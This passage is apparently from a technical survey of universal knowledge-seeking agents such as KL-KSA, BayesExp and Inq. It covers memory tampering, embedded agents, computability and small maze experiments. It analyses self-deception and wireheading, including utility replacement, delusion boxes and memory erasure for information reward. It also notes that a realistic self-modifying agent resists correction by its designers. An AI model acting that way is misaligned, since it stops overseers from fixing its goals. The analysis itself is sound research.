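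KL-KSA does not always avoid the trap, however. If entering is informative, the agent weighs what it would learn by entering against everything it would miss afterwards. Suppose the screen instead shows three unknown binary digits once and then goes dark for good. Entering is now worth 3 bits, and each step of delay reduces that by a tenth, or 0.3 bits. The first two tries of B are each worth slightly more than 0.3 bits, so the agent makes them first. If both give 0, a third try is worth only 0.27 bits, so the agent enters the room, 80% sure which environment it is in and with no way to find out for certain. A more patient agent would stay outside longer, but for any fixed γ below 1 it eventually enters.

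From then on the theorem about untried actions holds trivially. The agent can't learn anything in the dark room under any policy, and it predicts that every action it could take there will have the same result. It still doesn't know what B would have given on the next try, but the theorem covers only actions that the agent could take from its current position. This applies to traps that the agent recognizes. A door that only might lead to a trap is more attractive, since trying it would show whether it does.

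## Agents that can change their memory, beliefs or goals (2012 onward)

The 2011 agent and KL-KSA both have utilities that depend on the history, and the proofs about them assume that the agent has a complete and accurate record of it. Orseau's argument to Muehlhauser that knowledge cannot be faked depends on the same assumption, since someone who hides a present in a cupboard and forgets about it can be surprised to find it.

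In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring placed the agent's memory in the environment, as they had done with its code a year earlier. At every step, the environment gives the agent a memory, which the agent treats as its history. Normally, this is the previous memory plus the latest action and observation, but the environment may also delete or rewrite entries. Most of the paper's results are about agents that do not account for this possibility.

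### Which memories an agent can trust

A deterministic agent can prove that some of its memories are false by working out which action it would have taken at each point, given the observations recorded up to then. If it remembers pulling the left lever when its policy was to pull the right one, its memory has been changed.

A record that passes this test may still be false. Orseau and Ring describe an environment that repeatedly lets the agent act for, say, ten steps, then deletes the last five entries from its memory and changes the last remaining observation. The agent really took every remaining action after the observations recorded before it, so the record passes the test. After 1,000 steps, the agent remembers only 500, and the environment has altered its memory 100 times.

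A reliable watch exposes this trick, because the number of entries no longer matches the number of steps. To fool an agent with such a watch, the environment has to fill in the missing entries, so it must predict how the agent would have acted in situations that never occurred. Orseau and Ring argue that it can do this for a prediction-seeker or a reward-seeker, because both may settle into behavior that a program can predict. From then on, the environment could switch the agent's memory at every step between a past of zeros and a past of ones.

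They argue that the knowledge-seeker is harder to fool. According to their Statement 3, no environment can alter the knowledge-seeker's memory more than a finite number of times without failing either the test of its actions or the watch. Suppose a program could always predict the agent's next action. Then some computable environment would match the true one for as long as the agent did what the program predicted, and would differ as soon as the agent did anything else. Because the agent would always do what the program predicted, it would never discover the difference. This contradicts Orseau's theorem that the agent learns the consequences of actions it does not take.

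This argument is not a proof, and Orseau and Ring point out a gap in it. An environment might turn a true record into a false one by a simple rule, such as swapping symbols, without predicting anything. The argument also relies on a convergence theorem for agents with intact memories, and on a class of environments so large that the agent never runs out of things to test. An agent that considers only eight environments soon finds all actions equally good, and its alphabetical rule for breaking ties then makes it easy to predict. Even if Statement 3 is true, it guarantees only that the number of alterations is finite and sets no upper limit on it. An agent that detects a false memory also still doesn't know what really happened.

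### Why the best policy may have to be random

Altered memory can also make every deterministic policy fail. In Orseau and Ring's example, the environment gives the agent the same memory, with reward 0, after each of its first two actions. From the third step on, the environment gives the agent that memory again if its action matches its second one, and a reward of 1 if it differs.

A deterministic agent always does the same thing when it has the same memory, so it repeats its second action and earns 0 forever. An agent that picks one of two actions at random earns 1 about half the time. With |A| actions, random choice earns 1 − 1/|A| on average. The paper gives 1/|A|, which matches only when there are two actions. In the standard model, by contrast, AIXI is both deterministic and optimal.

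The same environment defeats a deterministic knowledge-seeking agent if the environment shows a new digit instead of the reward. The agent prefers to try the other action, but it can only detect that it has been repeating itself if its memory records the repetition.

An agent that knows its memory may be false has to ask which environments could have produced that memory. It may not even know how many steps have passed. For agents that only observe, Orseau and Ring propose giving a memory m the probability

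P(m) = (1/Γ) · Σ w(q) · (sum of γₜ over all steps t at which environment q produces m),

where the first sum runs over all environments q, γₜ is the weight of step t and Γ is the total of these weights. An environment that always produces m contributes its whole prior weight. One that runs through all possible memories once contributes only a small part of its weight, and less the later it reaches m. For an agent that acts, they average over all the action sequences it could have taken, because working out what it actually did leads to an infinite regress. They suspect that there may be no perfect, canonical way to assign these probabilities.

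This matters more to a knowledge-seeker than to a reward-seeker. Both need the probabilities to choose their actions, but a knowledge-seeker also needs them to measure what it has learned.

### The agent as a part of the environment

In the companion paper, Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, go further and remove the oracle that ran the agent's code in their earlier models. The agent is now a block of memory in the environment, and the environment does all the computing. Write x₁ for the block's initial contents and xₜ for its contents at step t. The value of a sequence of contents is

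V(x₁…xₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(x₁…xₜ) + V(x₁…xₜ)], summed over all possible contents xₜ,

and the best agent is the x₁, up to some maximum length, with the highest value. There are no separate actions or observations. The programmers choose x₁, and after that the environment determines everything.

One of their examples is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple local rules. The agent is a square of cells, and its utility is 1 for as long as a pattern inside it, called its "heart", stays intact. Other patterns drift in from outside and can destroy the heart, so the best initial square is one that avoids them for as long as possible. The agent may need to learn about its surroundings to do this, but its cells need not contain a description of its utility function, which is part of the definition of V.

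A knowledge-seeker of this kind would have u = −ρ(x₁…xₜ), so the best block would be one whose successive contents rule out as many universes as possible. It could not fake discoveries by filling itself with digits that its own code computes, because all universes that run the code correctly would produce the same digits. Forgetting would not help either, because u depends on the block's entire past. But the block could overwrite each discovery with the next, remembering nothing, and lose no utility, just as the simpleton of the previous model scored well without understanding what it saw.

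In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write that the framework seems to capture all the problems of being embedded in an environment, but they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Orseau had heard similar complaints by 2013. He answered that the aim was to get closer to the real world, and that people who find the framework too hard to work with should blame the world instead.

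### Three ways to judge a future self

Everitt et al. studied agents that change their own goals. In their model, each action has two parts, an ordinary action and a choice of the utility function or policy the agent will use from the next step on. Let u and π be the agent's current utility function and policy, u′ and π′ the ones it is about to install, and h′ the history after the next observation. The three kinds of agent value an action as follows.

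| Agent | Value of an action | What it does about self-modification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | E[u′(h′) + γ · V(π, h′)] | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | E[u(h′) + γ · V(π, h′)] | Is indifferent to it |
| Realistic | E[u(h′) + γ · V(π′, h′)] | Avoids harmful changes |

The hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have then. The other two score every future moment by their present utility function. Only the realistic agent takes into account that the policy it installs will choose its later actions.

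For example, suppose an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. The hedonistic agent submits the command, because every future moment would then score 1 whatever happens on the board. The ignorant agent is indifferent to submitting it, because its formula doesn't depend on which utility function it installs, so it may harm itself by accident. The realistic agent predicts that it would win fewer games if it were always satisfied, so it does not submit the command.

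Everitt et al. prove a theorem for each case. For realistic agents, they prove that if the first policy is optimal, every policy it later installs will also act optimally by the original utility function, in all situations that actually arise. The proof is by induction. If a new policy would act badly after one possible observation, installing it would lower the expected utility, so an optimal policy would not install it. The theorem holds however the agent breaks ties, whereas Hibbard had proved only that some optimal policy leaves itself unchanged.

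The fourth combination is an agent that foresees its future policy but scores the future by its future utility function. Everitt et al. remark that it behaves like the hedonistic agent. So of the four combinations, only the realistic one makes self-modification harmless, which is what their "if and only if" means.

"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" (2016) includes knowledge-seeking among the utility functions its theory covers. It uses u(h) = 1 − ρ(h), which differs from Orseau's version by a constant because utilities in the theory must lie between 0 and 1. A hedonistic knowledge-seeker, which judges future events by whatever utility function it will have then, would replace this function with the constant 1 and have no further reason to learn. A realistic one, which judges them by its current utility function and anticipates how modifications would change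 its behavior, would keep the function, since a successor with constant utility would rule out fewer environments.

The theorem assumes that observations do not depend on the agent's past self-modifications. It therefore does not cover the Simpleton Gambit, in which the environment reads the agent's code and shows it more if it has become a simpleton. The realistic agent must also know what each self-modification does, and Everitt et al. call removing this requirement an important next step.

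One drawback they mention is that a realistic agent resists correction if its designers gave it the wrong utility function. Another is that it may remove any random exploration its designers built in, because such exploration lowers expected utility. The knowledge-seeker has no such conflict over exploration, but it would resist correction like any other realistic agent.

### A bit that the agent can forget

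The distinction in Everitt et al. can be applied to a simple example, although they do not work out what happens when a knowledge-seeker can erase its memory or replace its prior. Suppose a hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent can look at the bit, erase its memory and look again.

Suppose the agent scores each look by how much its future self will learn from it. The first look gives 1 bit. Erasing the agent's memory returns its beliefs to 50% each, so the second look gives another bit. By this count, n looks give n bits, so the agent will spend its life erasing and relearning the same fact. With γ = 0.9 and an erasure between looks, this plan is worth 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3 bits, compared with 1 bit for looking once.

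Now suppose the agent scores looks by its present beliefs, applied to everything that will really happen. The first look still gives 1 bit. After that, only the environments with the right value are left, and they all predict the same result for every later look, so later looks give 0 bits. Erasing the memory only wastes time. If there is a second hidden bit, an agent that looks at both in turn gets 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 bits, while one that looks at the first, forgets it, looks again and then turns to the second gets 1 + 0.9³ ≈ 1.73.

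To reason like this, the realistic agent only has to predict, when it considers erasing its memory, what will happen afterwards, so it does not have to store the true history. In Everitt et al.'s terms, erasing a memory means installing a policy that ignores everything before a certain step, so their theorem covers it.

The same reasoning applies to a change of prior. Suppose the agent knows that the bit is 0 and that every look will show 0. It could install a prior under which each of the next 1,000 looks reveals a separate digit, with all 2^1000 sequences equally likely. Its future self would gain 1 bit of information from every look. Under the new prior ρ′, 1 − ρ′ reaches 0.999 after ten looks, whereas under the present prior ρ, 1 − ρ is 0.5 after the first look and stays there. A hedonistic agent therefore installs the new prior, but a realistic agent refuses as long as anything else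 is left to learn, because its successor would spend 1,000 steps looking at a bit whose value the agent already knows.

Whether the agent gains by erasing its memory depends on how its utility defines information gain. The two definitions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between successive beliefs and the fall in their entropy, lead to the same behavior only if beliefs change by Bayes' rule, which erasing a memory violates. Under the entropy definition, forgetting the bit loses 1 bit, which the next look regains. Under the Kullback–Leibler definition, forgetting is itself a gain. If the agent was 99% sure of the bit, going back to 50% counts as 2.3 bits, more than twice what a new look could bring. If it was completely sure, the gain is infinite.

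| How the agent scores learning | Forgetting a known bit in order to look again | Writing itself a false memory | Installing a prior under which everything looks new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present prior, applied to the true history | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Present prior, applied to whatever its memory contains | Loss | Gain | No gain |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence between successive beliefs | Gain | Gain | Gain |
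| Fall in the entropy of its beliefs | No gain | Gain, if the false memory removes uncertainty | No gain |

Only the first definition resists all three kinds of tampering, but it gives the agent no reason to keep what it has learned. Once nothing is left to discover, a realistic knowledge-seeker is indifferent between remembering everything and forgetting it all, because neither changes the true history. The second definition rewards remembering, but an agent that uses it can also score well by creating a memory of 1,000 digits it never saw.

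Choosing the right utility function removes an agent's own motive for tampering, but none of these definitions protects the agent from outsiders, so someone still has to guard its memory. If a technician erases that memory every night, the realistic knowledge-seeker looks at the same bit every morning, because it plans from the memory it has.

### Universal agents that model themselves (2025 and 2026)

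Recent work on embedded agents mostly addresses a different problem, which is how an agent can predict a world that contains itself. Its agents seek reward, so its implications for knowledge-seekers have to be inferred.

Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct approach, "joint AIXI", which uses one universal distribution to predict the whole sequence of actions and observations, as if the same rules generated both. They prove that its predictions can fail even in a world that copies each action back as the next observation. For certain uncomputable action sequences, the probability it gives to the true observations goes to zero. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence. It does learn every deterministic environment if its predictions are rescaled to sum to 1.

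This failure could be worse for a knowledge-seeker. Orseau's convergence argument needed a positive lower bound on ρ(h), given by the prior weight of the true program, and no such bound exists here. An agent with utility −log₂ ρ(h) could in principle gain unlimited bits from a world that only echoes it. Unlike a reward-seeker, it would have a motive to look for sequences that produce this gain, though whether it could find them is an open question. Rescaling at least makes the gain per step shrink to zero.

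*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* avoids the mismatch differently. Its agents hold beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, and the class of universes they consider is large enough to include the one they are acting in. The construction uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. The agents are uncertain about their own future actions and learn from seeing what they do.

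That undermines Orseau's explanation of why knowledge can't be faked, because such an agent does not already know what it would put into its environment. Suppose an embedded knowledge-seeker gives equal weight to universes in which it presses the left button and universes in which it presses the right one. Pressing either button rules out half of them, so its utility rises from −1 to −1/2 before it has observed anything outside itself. If it also has a delusion box, the digits it asks the box to print can count as discoveries.

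An agent with utility −ρ(h) eventually runs out of things to learn about itself, because ρ(h) again cannot fall below the prior weight of the true universe. If the agent chooses at random, the logarithmic utility keeps rewarding every choice as new information, as it did with the fair coin. KL-KSA's utility would stop rewarding these choices once the agent knew that it was choosing at random.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that a universal prior over universes never treats an agent and its environment as independent. A universe in which the two share a program takes fewer bits to describe than one in which they don't, so the prior gives it more weight. For example, an agent that thinks it has a twin learns something about the twin from its own choice. This is a problem for any attempt to count only what the agent learns about the environment and leave out what it learns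 about itself.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, show that a universal agent can work without a model of its environment. Their agent predicts the future reward from each action, given the complete history, and acts at random a small fraction of the time. They prove that its shortfall from the best possible value can be made as small as one likes in the long run, if its class of predictors contains the true one. This design does not carry over to knowledge-seeking as it stands, because a knowledge-seeker measures its progress by the weights of environments, which this agent does not keep. The agent also needs an intact history.

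This work does not overturn the results about self-tampering, partly because it does not address them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explicitly leaves out the possibility that the agent or the environment modifies the agent's policy, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how an AIXI with a reflective oracle would treat its own self-improvement. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), however, discusses learners that edit their own hypotheses and memory, and warns that edits which raise utility can destroy the ability to learn. A knowledge-seeking agent that judges such edits by its current beliefs has a reason to avoid losing that ability as long as it has something left to learn.

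## Computability, and tests in small worlds (2013 to 2026)

No computer can run KL-KSA or any of the other agents described so far, but some incomputable problems are harder than others. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter worked out how incomputable the knowledge-seeking agents are. They hold that an ideal model is useless unless an ordinary computer can at least approximate it.

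### How incomputable the agents are

The arithmetical hierarchy ranks questions by how many alternating "there is" and "for all" clauses they need, starting from a condition that a program can check. "Program p stops" needs one clause ("there is a step at which p stops"). "Program p prints for ever" needs two ("for all n, there is a step by which p has printed n symbols"). This section uses three levels of the hierarchy.

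- A quantity is computable if a program can work it out to any precision and then stop.
- It is limit computable (level Δ⁰₂) if a program can produce a series of guesses that settles on the right value, though nobody can tell when it has settled.
- At level Δ⁰₃, the program that makes the guesses also needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program stops.

The mixture ξ can be approximated from below by running all environment programs in parallel and adding each program's weight once it has reproduced the history. The total rises towards ξ, but one never knows how much is missing, because a slow program may still reproduce the history later. This makes ξ limit computable. The agents' values are also limit computable, because they are calculated from ξ and the environments by addition, multiplication, division and logarithms, which preserve limit computability.

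Universal knowledge-seeking agents can't be computable, because the universal mixture itself is not. If it were, a short program could compute the mixture's probabilities for the next binary digit and print the less likely digit each time. The mixture would then give the program's first t digits a probability of at most 2^(−t). But this program belongs to the class, so it has a positive weight c, and the mixture must always give its output a probability of at least c, which is impossible once 2^(−t) is less than c.

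Choosing the best action is harder than estimating its value. If two actions have exactly the same value, their estimates may keep changing order forever, from 0.501 and 0.499 to 0.499 and 0.501 and back. An agent that always picks the action with the higher estimate would then never settle on one. An agent that switches only when the other action's estimate is at least 0.01 higher does settle, and its choice is at most about 0.01 worse than the best one.

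Leike and Hutter prove the corresponding bounds for Shannon-KSA and KL-KSA with a finite horizon. For any ε above zero, there is a limit-computable policy that is always within ε of optimal. The exactly optimal policies are at level Δ⁰₃. Leike and Hutter don't know whether the Δ⁰₃ bound can be improved, but they expect that it can't. AIXI also has a limit-computable policy within ε of optimal, so by this measure knowledge-seeking is no harder to compute than reward-seeking.

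The ε matters to a knowledge-seeker because the amount it can still learn shrinks towards zero. In the earlier example, trying action B again after nine zeros is worth about 0.009 bits. A one-step planner with ε = 0.01 may then choose any action, so it may never try B again and stay 99.8% sure forever. With a fixed ε, the convergence proof for KL-KSA shows only that the best remaining plan ends up worth no more than about ε, so some errors about untried actions can remain. An ε that shrinks with time avoids this. Leike and Hutter use a shrinking ε to build a limit-computable reward-seeker that explores by seeking information and is weakly asymptotically optimal.

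Their paper also covers the rescaling that keeps Shannon-KSA from choosing a useless action when some programs stop printing. The rescaled mixture is still limit computable. The seemingly cleaner method of removing the contribution of all programs that stop printing requires knowing which programs print forever. Leike and Hutter prove that, for at least some choices of the universal programming language, the resulting mixture is not limit computable.

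Limit computability doesn't make an agent practical, because it puts no bound on how long the guesses take to settle. All the tests below replace the universal class with a far smaller one.

### A maze with one dispenser

In 2013, Orseau et al. defined KL-KSA, tested it in a variety of toy experiments and reported that it behaved as expected. John Aslanides compared it with the two entropy-seekers and AIXI in his 2016 thesis, *AIXIjs*, and he, Leike and Hutter compared the agents again in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*.

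Their world is a maze of 10 by 10 tiles. One tile holds a dispenser, which gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step. An agent starts in the top left corner and sees only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls. The dispenser looks like an empty tile until it gives a reward, so the agent has to stand on a tile to find out whether the dispenser is there. The knowledge-seekers treat the reward as just another observation.

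The agents choose actions with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and spends more simulations on plans that have looked good so far. Each agent gets 600 simulations per step and looks six steps ahead. With geometric discounting at γ = 0.99, those six steps carry less than 6% of the total weight, so the agents plan much less far ahead than their definitions require.

Aslanides gave the agents two sets of hypotheses.

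- With the location model, the agent knows the whole maze and the payment probability, but not where the dispenser is. It has one hypothesis per open tile, fewer than 100 in total, all equally likely at the start.
- With the tile model, the agent learns every tile separately. It doesn't know the layout, how many dispensers there are or how often they pay.

The table gives the share of reachable tiles that each agent had visited after 200 steps, averaged over 50 runs in the same maze, with one standard deviation.

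| Agent | Location model | Tile model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL-KSA | 77.2% ± 20.6 | 98.8% ± 0.9 |
| Square-KSA | 66.2% ± 27.4 | 86.9% ± 7.8 |
| Shannon-KSA | 65.9% ± 29.6 | 72.7% ± 10.0 |

KL-KSA comes first in both columns, but the first column is a poor measure of how well it seeks knowledge. With the location model, a single reward rules out every other location, so an agent that finds the dispenser has nothing left to learn. KL-KSA then values all actions equally and chooses among them at random. The entropy-seekers stay on the dispenser, which is now the only source of randomness in their world and gives Shannon-KSA about 0.81 bits per step. The thesis attributes KL-KSA's lead at least partly to its random walk. An agent that found the dispenser at once and then stood still would have scored near zero on this measure, despite having learned everything. The lead of 11 points is also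 only slightly more than twice its standard error.

The second column is better evidence. With the tile model, finding one dispenser gives KL-KSA no information about the other tiles, so it keeps exploring. It had visited over 90% of the maze after 100 steps. In one illustrated run it found the dispenser early, ignored it and kept exploring. The differences between the three agents in this column are many times larger than their standard errors.

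The KL-KSA agent that visited nearly 99% of the tiles was maximizing an approximation of information gain designed for this kind of maze, because the exact value took too much computation. Aslanides took the probability of a dispenser on each tile, rescaled these probabilities to sum to 1, and measured how much the entropy of the result fell. This treats the maze as if it held exactly one dispenser.

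Shannon-KSA's poor result with the tile model surprised Aslanides, who suspects the planner caused it. Tree search has to weigh a plan's estimated value against how rarely it has tried that plan, and for this it needs the highest and lowest possible utilities. Square-KSA's utility lies between −1 and 0, and KL-KSA's can't exceed the entropy of its initial beliefs. Shannon-KSA's has no upper limit, so the experimenter has to guess one. If the guess is too low, the agent chases very unlikely observations. After v visits to an empty tile, the chance of a payment there is at most 1/(v + 2), but the surprise it would bring keeps growing. If the guess is too high, all plans look almost equally worthless, so their estimated values barely guide the search. This explanation is plausible, though the thesis doesn't test it separately.

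### AIXI in the same maze, and a result nobody explained

AIXI in these experiments is a Bayesian reward-seeker with the same small hypothesis sets and equal starting weights. It explores more with the tile model than with the location model, because under the tile model finding one dispenser doesn't rule out a better one elsewhere. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* plots its coverage and notes that it effectively stops exploring at around step 150 with either model. Under the location model, staying put is optimal once the agent knows where the only dispenser is, so the defect Orseau proved in 2010 isn't needed to explain why it stops, though the behavior looks similar.

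The thesis also reports that Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA collected more reward than AIXI with the location model. This is partly because the dispenser is the only source of both noise and reward, so an agent addicted to the noise also collects the reward. But AIXI should have found and used the dispenser at least as well. The result was similar when Aslanides gave AIXI's planner 2,000 simulations and the others 600. He thought a bug was unlikely, since the agents differ by a single line of code, and he left the question open.

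The gap may also come from testing in only one maze, a possibility the thesis does not list. A Bayesian reward-seeker has the highest expected reward averaged over its prior, which here covers all the places where the dispenser could be. All 50 runs used one maze with the dispenser in one corner, and another agent can do better in that maze but worse in most of the others. Repeating the test with the dispenser in random places would show how much of the gap this accounts for. Until somebody does so, the comparison with AIXI doesn't support much.

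### The noisy tile

In a second test, Aslanides put a tile next to the starting position that produces uniformly random observations. He drew them from a large enough set that each one was less probable than anything else the agent expected to see. Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA went to this tile and stayed there. KL-KSA explored the maze as usual, since noise doesn't change its beliefs about which environment it is in.

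Aslanides built this world to defeat the entropy-seekers, so it shows that the programs follow their definitions but doesn't measure how often such a trap would occur elsewhere. The first experiment is better evidence on that question, because the entropy-seekers got stuck on the dispenser even though nobody had put it there as a trap.

### What small hypothesis sets leave out

In all these tests, someone who knew the world wrote the list of hypotheses, which included the truth or something close to it. The list grows quickly as it covers more possible worlds. A 6 by 6 grid with only walls and empty tiles already has 2^36, or about 70 billion, possible layouts. A longer list slows KL-KSA more than AIXI, because KL-KSA has to compute the entropy of its beliefs at every simulated step. In the worst case, its planning time grows with the square of the number of hypotheses, while AIXI's grows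 linearly. With 100 hypotheses, five actions and the settings above, KL-KSA needs roughly 180 million operations per action and AIXI needs 1.8 million.

The experiments also don't test the central claim about self-deception. *AIXIjs* tests only a reward-seeker with the tile that inflates every reward, and that agent heads straight for the tile once it comes within its six-step horizon. Repeating the test with KL-KSA would require adding such a tile to the agent's hypotheses. By its definition, KL-KSA should then visit the tile once or twice to learn what it does and lose interest. Later researchers reused the software for other agents. *Roger the robot :)* gives the commands for running Inq, the strongly optimal agent of Cohen and colleagues, 50 times each on 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 grids.

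### When the agent can't foresee its own programs

Orseau argued that knowledge can't be faked because an agent already knows what it would put into its environment. That is true of an agent that can foresee the output of any program it writes. An agent on a real computer can't foresee every output, so the delusion box seems to become a problem again. What follows is inferred from the definitions. The maze experiments don't test it, because no agent in them can write programs.

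Suppose an agent's predictor takes a million steps to compute a probability for the next binary digit. The agent instructs its delusion box to run the same predictor and print whichever digit gets the lower probability. This takes slightly more than a million steps, which a fast enough computer can handle. The proof that the mixture isn't computable uses the same program, here applied to a real agent's predictor. The predictor gives every printed digit a probability of at most 1/2, so an agent with the logarithmic utility gains at least one bit per step forever from a world with no randomness. The ideal Shannon-KSA could gain only a limited amount in total, because it would learn to predict the program.

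A bounded version of KL-KSA resists this better. Once it has decided that it can't tell the digits from coin tosses, it treats them as noise and loses interest. But its interest depends on how it describes its own ignorance, as with the coin under the cup. An ideal agent gives the right value of the billionth binary digit of π probability 1 and gains nothing by printing it. A bounded agent may hold "it is 0" and "it is 1" as two hypotheses about a fixed fact, in which case it gains a full bit by printing the digit. It can do the same with each digit that follows, so it prefers its own computations whenever the outside world offers less than one bit per step.

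The agent's goal was to learn which environment it is in, but two environments that run its programs correctly will both print the same digit of π. So by the original definition the gain is not real, although the agent cannot tell. One could still defend the agent, because it does learn something true, and people do mathematics for similar reasons.

A designer might require that an observation counts only if the agent could not have computed it. Checking this can take as much computation as computing the observation. A rule that is easier to check would ignore the output of any program the agent wrote, but then the agent couldn't learn from its own simulations or instruments, which also run on code. It is hard to see a rule that would exclude computed digits of π but allow data processed by telescope software.

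Limited planning causes a different problem. An agent that looks six steps ahead won't notice that a door seven steps away leads to most of what there is to learn, and it may enter a trap whose harm lies beyond its horizon. The result that KL-KSA avoids inescapable traps assumes that the agent can plan far enough ahead to foresee the information it would lose.

### Information gain in neural networks

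*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* notes that most reinforcement learning in 2017 still explored by occasionally taking a random action. This works badly in mazes. In the thesis, a standard learner that took 5% of its actions at random rarely found the dispenser, and its average reward was still negative after 200 steps.

One of the few exceptions the paper lists is VIME (variational information maximizing exploration), which Houthooft, Chen, Duan and colleagues published in 2016. It applies the idea of KL-KSA to neural networks. The agent trains a network to predict the results of its actions, and it keeps a normal distribution for every weight instead of a single number. It updates these distributions after each new experience. The agent then receives a bonus on top of the ordinary reward, equal to a constant times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old distributions to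 the new ones. For example, if the distribution for one weight changes from a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 to a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, that weight adds about 0.24 bits to the divergence.

This is the same formula as KL-KSA's, but three things have changed.

1. KL-KSA plans for information that it expects to gain. VIME measures the gain afterwards and learns from experience which situations bring bonuses, and the bonuses have often gone by the time it returns.
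2. The hypotheses are settings of one network. The true environment needn't be among them, and the proof that KL-KSA learns the results of untried actions requires the true environment to have positive weight.
3. Two settings of the weights can make identical predictions. A shift from one to the other counts as information gain although the agent expects exactly the same of the world as before.

VIME's bonus is also one of the definitions that reward forgetting, because it compares successive beliefs. Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train on new data. If a network forgets one part of its world while it studies another, the agent earns the bonus again by going back. This can happen even if the agent has no plan to erase its memory. I infer this from the formula. Retraining on stored experiences would reduce the effect.

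Later methods mostly train an ensemble, a handful of separate networks that predict the same thing, and plan towards situations where the networks disagree. Shyam and colleagues (2019) and Sekar and colleagues (2020) did this with learned models that let the agent look several steps ahead, as KL-KSA does. The networks correspond to the environments on the agent's list, and their disagreement corresponds to the entropy of the mixture minus the average noise.

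| Predictions of the five networks | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Estimated gain in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 from all five | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4, 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.014 |

In the second row, all members predict that the lamp behaves like a fair coin, and the agent ignores it. The third row is what one would expect from networks that have seen the lamp a limited number of times. Their predictions still differ slightly, so the lamp keeps attracting the agent a little, and it always will if training never makes the predictions match. In a world where little else is left to learn, the lamp's 0.014 bits per step may be the most the agent can gain. Five similar networks trained on similar data can also agree on a wrong prediction, which leaves the agent no incentive to check it.

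Researchers have only recently begun to analyse formally what bonuses of this kind guarantee. The methods of 2019 and 2020 came without such an analysis, and much of the related work on planning with uncertain models either measures only uncertainty about the world's dynamics or doesn't address worlds where reward is rare. So the theorems about KL-KSA apply to an agent that nobody can run, and its guarantees don't carry over to the practical agents that use its formula.

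## Curious reward-seekers and fatal experiments (2014 to 2021)

KL-KSA learns to predict the results of every action open to it but does nothing with this knowledge. AIXI would use the knowledge, but it may stop exploring before acquiring it. From 2014 onwards, Hutter and his co-authors combined the two in agents that seek reward and use information gain to decide when and how to explore. These agents have the long-run guarantees that AIXI lacks, but in a dangerous world the same guarantees imply that the agent eventually tries something fatal.

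### BayesExp

Lattimore and Hutter introduced BayesExp in 2014, and Leike later revised it. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes the revised version. At each step, the agent calculates how much information it would expect to gain by acting like KL-KSA. If this exceeds a threshold, it acts like KL-KSA for a burst of steps whose length depends on its horizon. Otherwise it maximizes expected reward, as AIXI does. Over time, the threshold shrinks towards zero and the bursts grow longer.

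BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that its average shortfall from the best available value goes to zero. Outside its exploration bursts, no policy is expected to yield more information than the threshold. By the same argument as for KL-KSA, the agent's predictions are then nearly right for every policy, so it can choose one with nearly the best expected reward.

The agent may lose a lot of reward during the bursts, but they take up a vanishing share of its time because it has a limited amount to learn. Suppose its prior has an entropy of 10 bits, the threshold at step t is 1/√t, and every burst lasts 500 steps. Each burst up to step t brings at least 1/√t bits in expectation, so the agent expects at most 10√t bursts. The expected share of its first t steps spent in bursts is therefore at most 5,000/√t, which is 5% at step ten billion. This calculation fails if the bursts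 grow in proportion to the agent's age, which is consistent with Lattimore and Hutter's older result that no policy is even weakly optimal under the discount function 1/(k(k+1)), where the horizon also grows in proportion to the agent's age.

### Why a strongly optimal agent needs chance

BayesExp is not strongly optimal, because its shortfall rises again whenever a new burst begins. No deterministic agent can be strongly optimal. Suppose the lever world has no trap and a deterministic agent with γ = 0.9 is in the dud, where the left lever gives a reward of 0.5 and the right lever gives nothing. The next step carries a tenth of the total weight, so each pull of the right lever lowers value by 0.05. If the agent pulls the right lever infinitely often, its shortfall is at least 0.05 infinitely often and never converges to zero. If it pulls the right lever only finitely often, it fails when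 there is a late prize, as AIXI did.

A random agent can avoid this problem by pulling the right lever with probability 1/t at step t. It then never stops testing that lever, and if the lever is a dud, its expected shortfall at step t is at most 0.5/t, which goes to zero.

A fixed schedule like this still fails in some computable environments. For example, the right lever might unlock the prize only if the agent pulls it at step 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The expected number of tests at those steps is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so the agent may easily miss the prize forever. If the probability of testing shrinks more slowly, the same problem arises with rarer opportunities, as Cohen and colleagues point out.

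### Inq

The "Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner", or Inq, ties its chance of exploring to what it expects to learn instead of to the clock. In the 2019 paper that introduced it, Cohen and colleagues build the rule from "expeditions". An m-step expedition is the plan for the next m steps with the highest expected information gain. At each step Inq may start a new expedition of any length, or take the next step of one that it could have started up to m − 1 steps ago. For each length m and each starting point, it does so with probability

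min{ 1/(m²(m + 1)), η · G },

where G is the information gain that the expedition promised at its start and η is a constant. If no expedition comes up, Inq maximizes expected reward. There are m possible starting points for each length, so the probabilities for length m add up to at most 1/(m(m + 1)), and over all lengths to at most 1.

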